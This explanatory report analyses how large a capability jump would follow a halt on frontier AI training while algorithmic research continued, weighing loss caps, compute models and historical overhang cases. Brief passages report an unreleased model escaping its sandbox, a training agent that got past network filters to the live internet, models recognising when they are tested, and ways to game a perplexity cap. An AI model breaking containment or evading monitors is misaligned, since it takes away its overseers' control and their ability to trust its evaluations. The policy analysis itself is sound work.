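# How large a capability jump would follow a halt in AI training if algorithmic research continued

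## What a halt stops, what continues, and how the jump is measured

Developers train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, by running a huge number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, over text and other data. The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Runs of that size need large data centres and few companies can pay for them, so many proposals for slowing AI down would use a law or an agreement to stop these runs, or limit their compute, until researchers know better how to keep the resulting systems safe. A *halt* here means an enforced stop or cap on frontier training runs. Unless the text states otherwise, research, small experiments and the use of existing models continue.

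The difficulty is that training methods keep improving during a halt, and a model's capability depends on those methods as well as on the compute used to train it. AI research agents, systems that propose, code, run and interpret machine-learning experiments with little human help, now do part of the work of improving them. Developers cannot use the improvements these agents find in a large run until *resumption*, the moment when large runs may start again. A developer could then put years of stored improvements into a single model.

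### The two stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text across a large corpus. Developers score it by its pretraining loss, the average error of its predictions on text it has not seen (perplexity is the same measure in another form). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

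The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things models learn this way. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on any of this, so a model can become much more useful without its pretraining loss changing.

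The stages of training that a halt stops depend on its wording. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay under them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A limit on perplexity alone would not restrict reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

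Other proposals limit operations or chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a FLOP cap, which gives each developer a budget of operations per period (10^21 a month, say), and a hardware cap, which limits the chips a developer may own and use. Both differ from a perplexity limit, which restricts a model's performance regardless of the compute used to train it. Under a FLOP cap, a developer can apply each new algorithmic improvement to training runs just below the cap, so the permitted models get steadily better, which a perplexity limit would prevent.

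### Why research survives a ban on large runs

Researchers usually discover better training methods by experimenting on small models, where a failure wastes little compute, rather than in frontier runs. They then scale up what works. The best-known example is the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it, run on one machine with eight chips, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-4's training run used about 500,000 times as much.

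Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. A quarter needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have fitted under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100s, a standard data-centre chip. These estimates cover only the experiments that the original papers reported, so they leave out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea still holds in large models. A halt would interrupt that checking. The figures are therefore good evidence that researchers could keep finding improvements under a strict cap, but much weaker evidence that they could tell which ones would hold in large models.

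AI agents already do research at this scale. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits the code of a small pretraining run on a single chip and checks the score, and reports that the agent outperformed human experts on that benchmark. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents worked out for themselves how to train a small pretrained model further, by reading datasets, writing training algorithms and comparing results. On average, the resulting model matched or beat the developer's own tuned version. The agents did this by recombining known methods and one another's models, which is useful but a smaller advance than inventing a new architecture like the Transformer.

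Developers could also keep improving existing large models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques applied after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run, so a ban aimed at large runs would not cover it.

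### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the combined effect of better methods in terms of compute. Suppose that reaching a certain pretraining loss takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the halt begins, and that two years later a new recipe reaches the same loss with 10^25 FLOP. The old recipe needs three times as much compute to match the new one, so the new one has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3. A run that uses 10^25 FLOP with the new recipe has an *effective compute* of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency gained since a reference date, in this case the start of the halt.

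Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. The line on the graph rises, and a better method shifts it to the left. The size of the shift is the gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the same idea to estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

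The conversion is convenient, but it hides two things. The first is that the size of the gain depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues calculated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for tuning a model on human instructions and preferences, produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions and none on many other language tests.

The other is scale. A method may help a large model far more than a small one, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. An improvement whose gain grows with the size of the run is *scale-dependent*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design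 in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Under a tight cap, researchers would see only the 1.1 saving and might well discard the method. If they kept it, they would get the factor of 4 in the first large run after the halt.

### The formula for the jump

The *jump* is the effective compute of the first large run after the halt divided by that of the last large run before it. Take the start of the halt as the reference date. The old run's effective compute is then simply its physical compute, C₀. The new run uses physical compute C₁ and benefits from an efficiency gain E, so its effective compute is C₁ × E. Dividing one by the other, and writing H for C₁/C₀, gives

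J = E × H

E includes only the efficiency gains that developers made during the halt and can use at full scale. H is the growth in physical compute from the last training run before the halt to the first one after it.

In the simplest case, efficiency triples every year, the halt lasts three years, every improvement works at full scale, and the first new run is as large as the last old one. Then E = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, H = 1 and J = 27. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compounds the same threefold yearly gain to about 27 by the end of 2026, but for ordinary progress with no halt. Because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, it is useful to express the jump in orders of magnitude, and 27 is about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

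Small changes in the yearly rate of improvement greatly change the jump, because the rate is raised to the power of the halt's length in years. Over three years, doubling every year gives an 8-fold gain, while a tenfold yearly gain gives 1,000-fold. Physical compute can also raise or lower the jump. If chip factories kept working through the halt and the first new run were four times the size of the last old one, the jump in the simplest case would be 108-fold. If the rules at first allowed only a run a tenth the size of the last old one, it would be 2.7-fold.

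J can also overstate the jump that people using AI would notice. Suppose a factor of 5 within the 27 came from methods that work just as well on the old model, as post-training methods often do. Developers would have applied those methods during the halt, so the step from the best available model to the new one would be 27/5, or 5.4. Larsen and colleagues similarly expect Pachocki's proposal to lead to a somewhat smaller jump than a cap on all capabilities would, because post-training can continue.

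### Compared with what?

People who argue about the size of the jump often use different baselines. J compares the first new model with the last old one. Another comparison is with the model that would have existed by then without a halt. The first new model can be more capable than the last old one but less capable than that hypothetical model.

Suppose, for illustration, that without a halt the physical compute of the largest run would also have tripled every year. Effective compute would then have grown ninefold a year, or 729-fold over three years. Every row of the table has E = 27, on the assumption that algorithmic research kept its full pace during the halt.

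| Physical compute of the first new run | Compared with the last model before the halt | Compared with the uninterrupted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last old run (H = 1) | 27 times more effective compute | 27 times less |
| 9 times the last old run (H = 9) | 243 times more | 3 times less |
| 27 times the last old run (H = 27) | 729 times more | Level |

In the first row, the new model is a big step up from any model people have worked with, but it is still well behind schedule. At ninefold growth a year, a factor of 27 is eighteen months of ordinary progress. That much progress arrives at once, and the halt still leaves AI eighteen months behind. Someone who warns of a sudden leap and someone who replies that the halt gained time may therefore both be right about this run. When Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could return to "something close to the original capabilities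 trend", they are comparing the new model with the schedule, and their claim is much stronger than saying that J is large.

### How progress might resume

An *overhang* is capability that developers could gain quickly if allowed, because algorithms or chips have improved without being used in large training runs. The jump is the capability gained from the overhang in the first large run after the halt. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two deliberately simple models of what follows a pause. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and developers catch up with it once the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a pause of length t delays everything by t.

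With the invented numbers above, the catch-up model gives a jump of 729, the bottom row of the table. The old-rate model gives no unusual jump, because the first new run is the next step developers would have taken without the halt. This is true only if E stays close to 1, which means that researchers found little during the halt or that little of what they found works at full scale.

Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where. Some of the essay's questions for narrowing it down correspond to terms in the formula. One is how much weaker a GPT-4-sized run would have been in 2018, which is a question about E because the compute is the same and only the methods differ. Another is whether a leading developer could do a 10^28 FLOP run straight away without wasting most of the extra compute, which is a question about how much of H is real. Stein-Perlman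 leans against full catch-up because developers learn by doing, so a 10^28 FLOP run would go better for a team that had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also speeds up further progress through revenue, investment and research tools. A halt would weaken these feedback loops but not end them, and existing research agents could keep working, though no new large models would improve them.

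An overhang does not necessarily lead to a jump. Stein-Perlman notes that if a ceiling stays in place and nobody can evade it, what developers would do without it hardly matters. A jump is a risk when the ceiling disappears suddenly, for instance because the policy expires, a court strikes it down or a government becomes alarmed by a rival.

Views differ on the size of the jump. Larsen and colleagues argue that it would be large unless the halt also limited algorithmic progress, because companies would keep finding better algorithms that they could not yet use. The jump would be small if *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is right that the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so that halving the second rate halves the first. If an agreement can restrict the research itself, the size of the jump would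 depend on the terms of the halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives an admittedly speculative estimate that criminalising such research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

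## The case that the jump would be large

Developers can't use better training methods in large runs during a halt, but they still want those methods, so they keep looking for them with the help of AI research agents. The methods they find accumulate until the halt ends, when developers can use all of them in one run. In December 2026, Larsen and colleagues applied this argument to the limit on pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed ten days earlier. That limit is a good test case because a developer could comply with it fully and still accumulate many unused methods.

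### Pachocki's loss cap

OpenAI tracks the log-perplexity of its pretrained models, where lower is better. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a score of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects that by then, today's methods of auditing a model's behaviour will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

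Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross the first common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and would then agree on the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full and points out that a naive common limit would stop Anthropic first, because its models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average error per piece. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this difference was not hard and that they were not yet making a specific proposal.

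Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of a training halt, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity "for at least the next few months". They support it but think other ways of slowing AI down would work better. One of their main worries is that it "incurs significant overhang unless we also limit algorithmic progress".

### How methods pile up

A loss cap limits how good a pretrained model may be, so a developer who finds a better method can use it only to pretrain an equally good model with less compute.

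Suppose that reaching the cap takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the day the cap begins, and that algorithmic efficiency then triples every year. The compute needed falls to 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after three, less than 4% of the original amount. The pretrained model is no better than before, and all the progress has gone into reducing the compute needed to train it. If the cap is then lifted, the developer can use the new methods in a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which will have 27 times the effective compute of the last run before the cap.

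The savings help explain why developers would keep up the research. Cheaper pretraining is worth money even when the product can't improve, and it frees chips for other work, including more research. The company with the best methods would also have an advantage over its competitors when training resumes. Larsen and colleagues assume that, without limits on algorithms, companies have an incentive to keep improving them.

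People had made much the same argument in earlier online forum debates about pausing AI. In their version, the size of the overhang depended on what the pause covered. If it covered all AI research, only chips would improve much while it lasted. If it covered only the largest training runs, both algorithms and chips would improve almost as fast as they would have anyway, and most of the overhang problem would remain. Research would shrink only a little under this narrower pause, because current models already earn money. Chip-making would hardly slow either, because the supply chain and scarce expertise limit it more than demand does. In the formula for the jump, J = E × H, both the efficiency gain (E) and the growth in physical compute (H) would therefore keep rising through the halt.

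The forum argument also held that a halt could draw some extra money into research. A halt would stop the leading companies from pulling further ahead, so a newcomer could use the time to learn what they already know and then compete with them when training resumes.

### What research agents add

None of this depends on AI doing the research, but if AI agents do speed it up, the stock of methods grows much faster because their contribution compounds. The *acceleration factor* is the pace of algorithmic progress with research agents divided by the pace without them. As an illustration, if efficiency grows threefold a year without agents and the acceleration factor is two, each year brings two years' worth of progress. Efficiency then grows ninefold a year, and three years of stored gains come to 729-fold instead of 27-fold.

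According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

A loss cap would also let the agents improve through later training. Larsen and colleagues think that training could produce a superhuman AI researcher. They think such a system could most likely go on to build even smarter AIs "despite a perplexity cap". If they are right, anyone who set a three-year cap expecting a threefold yearly gain would badly underestimate the methods accumulated by the end.

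### How the stock gets out

Larsen and colleagues describe two ways the stored methods could be used in a large training run: the parties might relax the standard, or a company might break it. In either case, Larsen and colleagues think "very quick catch-up growth" could follow. The temptation to break the standard would probably grow with time, since a company would gain far more by defecting after three years than after three months.

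The same authors also model how capabilities would develop under several proposals for slowing AI. In their comparison, the cap applies to general capabilities rather than to pretraining loss alone. No developer has yet come out of a long halt, so these simulations show what follows from the authors' assumptions and are not separate evidence for them.

Almost every way of slowing AI down, not only a loss cap, stores up something that developers could use later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving computing power away from capabilities research and towards uses such as serving customers. Companies could later move it back, and Larsen and Dean expect a spike in progress if they did. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as a rule that developers must do AI research with models some months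 old. Such a rule leaves newer and more capable models waiting for use. A loss cap mostly stores up knowledge, which is much easier to steal than a data centre.

### Leaks and theft

Training methods stored during a halt can do harm before it ends if they leak. A method is code and ideas, so an employee can carry it to another company or an intruder can copy it. If it reaches a developer outside the agreement that has enough chips for a large run, the jump happens there while everyone inside the agreement is still waiting. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that if developers keep accumulating algorithmic progress and China steals it, that would probably bring the slowdown to a sudden end.

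The companies behave as if a thief would gain a lot, though the amount is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative when assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". After a long halt there would be far more such information to protect. Its value to a thief would depend on the thief's chips and on whether methods that worked in small experiments also work in a very large run.

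### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, published two days after the AI Futures analysis, includes a milder form of the overhang argument among its objections. As Lorica summarises it, developers held back by a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he is in a good position to know what a frontier developer would do with the time. He still wants some form of coordination, and argues that the industry must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight.

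The other objection is that a limit on pretraining gives developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The numbers Kaplan uses come partly from OpenAI's published losses. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports them alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

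| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly identical losses, but their scores differ by 22 points. A cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". According to Faisal, Kaplan would rather track a capability score taken after all training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI is accelerating its own development.

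Kaplan's two objections describe developments with opposite effects on the jump. Better pretraining methods that developers can't yet use make it larger. Gains from reinforcement learning reach users during the cap, so they reduce the gap between the best existing model and the first new one. Pretraining research and reinforcement learning also compete for the same researchers and chips, so a company that puts all its resources into reinforcement learning will accumulate fewer unused pretraining methods.

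Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress comes from lower perplexity and how much from other improvements. It fits the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. With perplexity held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. On these figures, a loss cap would at most halve the pace of progress (the 95% confidence interval for the remaining pace is 35% to 75%).

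At those rates, models would gain about 21 points during a three-year cap, compared with 40 on the open-model trend. A developer that caught up fully when training resumed would gain the missing 19 points in one step, almost as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Some of those 19 points would come from larger runs rather than better algorithms, because both lower perplexity. Ivanov is also unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap has pushed everyone towards post-training. Extra work on post-training could raise the 6.9 figure and make the jump smaller.

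Cheating during the halt would also shrink the jump. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, so it would pass any cap based on that measure. A subtler trick of this kind could let a company use its new methods during the halt without changing its official score. To catch that, auditors would have to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

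### Where the argument needs more support

The argument is strong on incentives but much weaker on the size of the jump. If algorithms improve threefold a year, three months of stored progress would make a large run only about 1.3 times as effective. Faisal mentions that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026. At the same rate, that delay would store a factor of about 1.14, which is hard to call a significant overhang. A cap lasting a few months would produce a large overhang only if progress were much faster than threefold a year. It may be, since Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A halt of several years would produce a large overhang even at the threefold rate.

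That calculation assumes that research keeps its pace for the whole halt. A loss cap makes this less certain, because the largest permitted pretraining run shrinks as methods improve. In the example above, it falls to a twenty-seventh of its original size in three years. Researchers would have to test their ideas at scales further and further below the intended one, and some of the ideas they stored would fail at full scale. The argument also depends on AI agents continuing to find improvements without full-scale experiments, and on developers being able to combine years of separate discoveries in their first attempt. Larsen and colleagues make a plausible case for quick catch-up growth, but the incentive to do research doesn't guarantee that these conditions would hold.

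### Whether a large jump would make the halt a mistake

Larsen and colleagues write that an overhang is "only net bad" if the effect of faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained from the delay. They mean serial time, which is calendar time in which one piece of work can build on another.

In the simplest case from the previous section, the first new run after a three-year halt would have 27 times the effective compute of the last old one, but could still leave AI eighteen months behind the uninterrupted trend. Safety researchers would have had those extra months before anyone trained a model that strong, but they would have lost the chance to study the models in between, which developers would otherwise have released one at a time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the type of work. Securing a data centre or setting up an inspection body mostly takes time, while researchers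 may need a more capable model to find out how it misbehaves.

The jump may also never happen, if the limits last or if governments and developers lift them only gradually. Given these possibilities, Larsen and colleagues favour Pachocki's cap even as it stands, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods, and they have published a version that limits research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

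## The case that the jump would be small

The jump can be large only if algorithmic research keeps its pace for the whole halt. People who expect a small jump doubt that it would, because the compute available for experiments has grown every year. If the pace of research depends on that growth, a halt that ended the growth would also slow research, and developers would have few new discoveries to apply when large training runs resumed.

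Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims can all be true if developers get much of the benefit of their chips from experiments done before the final training run.

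### A model in which compute pays for ideas

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker turned this idea into a forecast in November 2025, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations. The first is

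Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so that A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into task length. The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. X is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

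Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to X^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

Steady algorithmic progress therefore needs steadily growing experimental compute. If X stays fixed, the fraction's denominator keeps rising and progress gradually slows.

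The last step uses the fact that the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Within the model, this means that F is a power law, so task length rises in proportion to effective compute raised to some fixed power γ. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + (λ/β) × growth rate of X)

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute, which is close to the ratio in OpenAI's record.

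One test of the power law compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the training method barely changes, so the models differ mainly in compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in task length, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's training text matched its size. The line flattens a little for the largest models.

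They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years, because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

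### From a slowdown to a halt

The equations behind these forecasts of slower growth can also describe a halt. The earlier examples assumed a three-year halt, with efficiency tripling every year beforehand. If experimental compute stops growing on the first day and β is 1, A drops out of the right side of the research equation, and efficiency rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. That amount is about 1.1 times the starting level (the natural logarithm of 3), so the gain after three years is 4.3-fold instead of 27-fold. If β is 0.5, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly, the gain is 7-fold.

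Under the power law, task length grows by a smaller factor than effective compute. With γ at 0.45, a 27-fold jump in effective compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete about 4.5-fold, equivalent to about fifteen months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace. A 4.3-fold jump slightly less than doubles their length, equivalent to under seven months of progress.

A ban on large training runs wouldn't by itself produce the smaller figure. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of a developer's research compute. A ban on large runs would free that tenth for experiments. If the developer also kept buying chips at the old rate, research would go at least as fast as before and the stored gain would be the full factor of 27. In the model, the jump is small only if experimental compute also stops growing, either because the rules require it or because investors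 stop paying for more chips.

The evidence for the model is also weakest on whether more experimental compute produces better methods, the question that matters most for the size of the jump after a halt. Compute, spending and staff all grew between 2019 and 2025, so we can't tell from the trend lines which of them drove progress. The Llama and Qwen comparison tests only the link between training compute and task length for a given method.

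The data also end in 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026. That is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality unless the company's compute also began to grow much faster.

### What changes if AI agents do the research

The main version of the model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI, so it cannot produce a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such a takeoff begins.

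In an appendix they add human researchers to the research equation, giving them about two-thirds of the weight and experimental compute one-third. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

AI agents could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. The appendix's figures imply that, with experimental compute fixed, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to research labour raised to the power 0.64. If labour grew 1.6-fold a year, efficiency would grow about 1.35-fold a year. If agents increased labour tenfold a year (an illustrative figure), efficiency would grow 4.3-fold a year and about 80-fold over three years, which is three times the stored gain in the simplest case.

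This calculation is generous to the agents because it assumes that more labour can always make up for missing experiments. A million agents with no way to test their ideas would probably stop making progress. Running the agents also takes chips that could otherwise run experiments.

A takeoff would also need the agents' own discoveries to supply the extra labour. On the same figures, each doubling of efficiency would have to produce about 1.6 doublings of research labour, or each round of improvement would be slower than the last. A halt would make this harder because developers couldn't use the new methods to train larger and more capable agents. Most of the extra labour would have to come from running existing agents more efficiently or training them further.

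Anthropic's recent decisions suggest that its leaders think AI labour matters to research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that legislation require a wait of more than 60 days. If only experimental compute limited research, these waiting periods would achieve very little.

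### Did other technologies catch up after a pause?

Past technologies also provide evidence that doesn't depend on any of these equations. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for past cases of catch-up growth and summarized his answer to the title's question as "No."

Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress from 21 AI Impacts case studies and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on cost and production. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs (such as engines for cars or chips for AI) had driven the recovery. He also looked at technologies that governments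 had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Drivers set new records from 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record didn't quite get back to its old trend before it stalled again.

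How large a jump looks depends on the baseline. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that four of the jet-car records each equalled between 12 and 25 years of progress at the trend just before them, but none equalled more than ten years when measured against a single straight line through the whole history.

The graph for fibre-optic cables looks even more like an overhang, but the pause came from the technology itself. Engineers needed three changes to work together before they could build the next generation of cable, so progress stalled and then came quickly. Under Prohibition, the United States did ban alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, and then fully reversed the ban. Heninger found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

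The interwar US Navy came up as a possible example of overhang after Heninger had published. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the great powers from building battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty ended in 1936, the United States built a huge fleet in which aircraft carriers had a central role. Heninger found figures in which the navy's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but he came to distrust them because they mixed warships with support vessels and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Of the other great powers, only Italy showed even a possible overhang. He also thought that tonnage mostly reflects how much a country is spending on its navy, and the United States was at war for most of those years.

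Heninger concludes that overhang is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, "if it is lifted at all."

### Why catch-up might be rare, and why AI might differ

Heninger's tentative explanations are more useful for judging an AI halt than the cases are. One is that governments seldom remove a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary stop to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. If an AI halt ended this way, a developer might never be allowed an unrestricted training run that used all the methods it had accumulated.

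A ban can also quickly push investors into other fields and lead students to choose other careers, and a company can't easily get back the researchers it has lost. Chip-making might slow too, because AI is a large part of the market for graphics processors and a halt could reduce the demand that funds better ones. Jet engines were different, because record-breaking cars made up almost none of their market. If Heninger is right about investment, a ban that covered only large training runs could still stop experimental compute from growing, which is the condition for a small jump in the Whitfill model. The ban would then also limit how much more physical compute, H, developers could add to the first new run.

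This explanation fits an industry funded by promises of future results better than one with large sales. Rojas notes that Anthropic, for example, sells coding and agent tools that businesses have built into their software. Such revenue could keep paying for better algorithms during a halt, much as militaries paid for the jet engine while the speed record barely moved.

The historical search also has a statistical problem. Heninger shows that catch-up growth is rare among technologies, but so are pauses with external causes, and he doesn't say how many of his several hundred graphs contain such a pause. If only a handful do, a single partial match among them is weak evidence of how often these pauses lead to catch-up.

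None of the technologies in the search had automated researchers who could work through the pause, which is their biggest difference from AI. AI agents won't change careers when the field becomes unfashionable, and a company can shut them down and restart them later without recruiting them again. This considerably weakens the argument about lost talent. It weakens the argument about lost money less, because somebody has to keep paying for the chips that the agents need to run and to test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, agents without enough chips would add much less to the stored methods than you would expect from their numbers.

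### The pauses of 2026

Frontier developers have recently paused some of their own training, which might seem to offer more direct evidence. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

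The September pause was broader. During a training run on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to access only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

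Anthropic's delay is closer to the kind of halt that would let unused methods accumulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Smaller-scale research continued. Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this research to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Amodei knows the company's research plans, but this prediction of partial catch-up is untested because the delayed run hasn't started. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security projects, which should reduce the number of new methods it finds in the meantime.

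It's unclear how much training the delay prevented. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its chips to later stages of training for a while. Nobody outside the company can easily check this.

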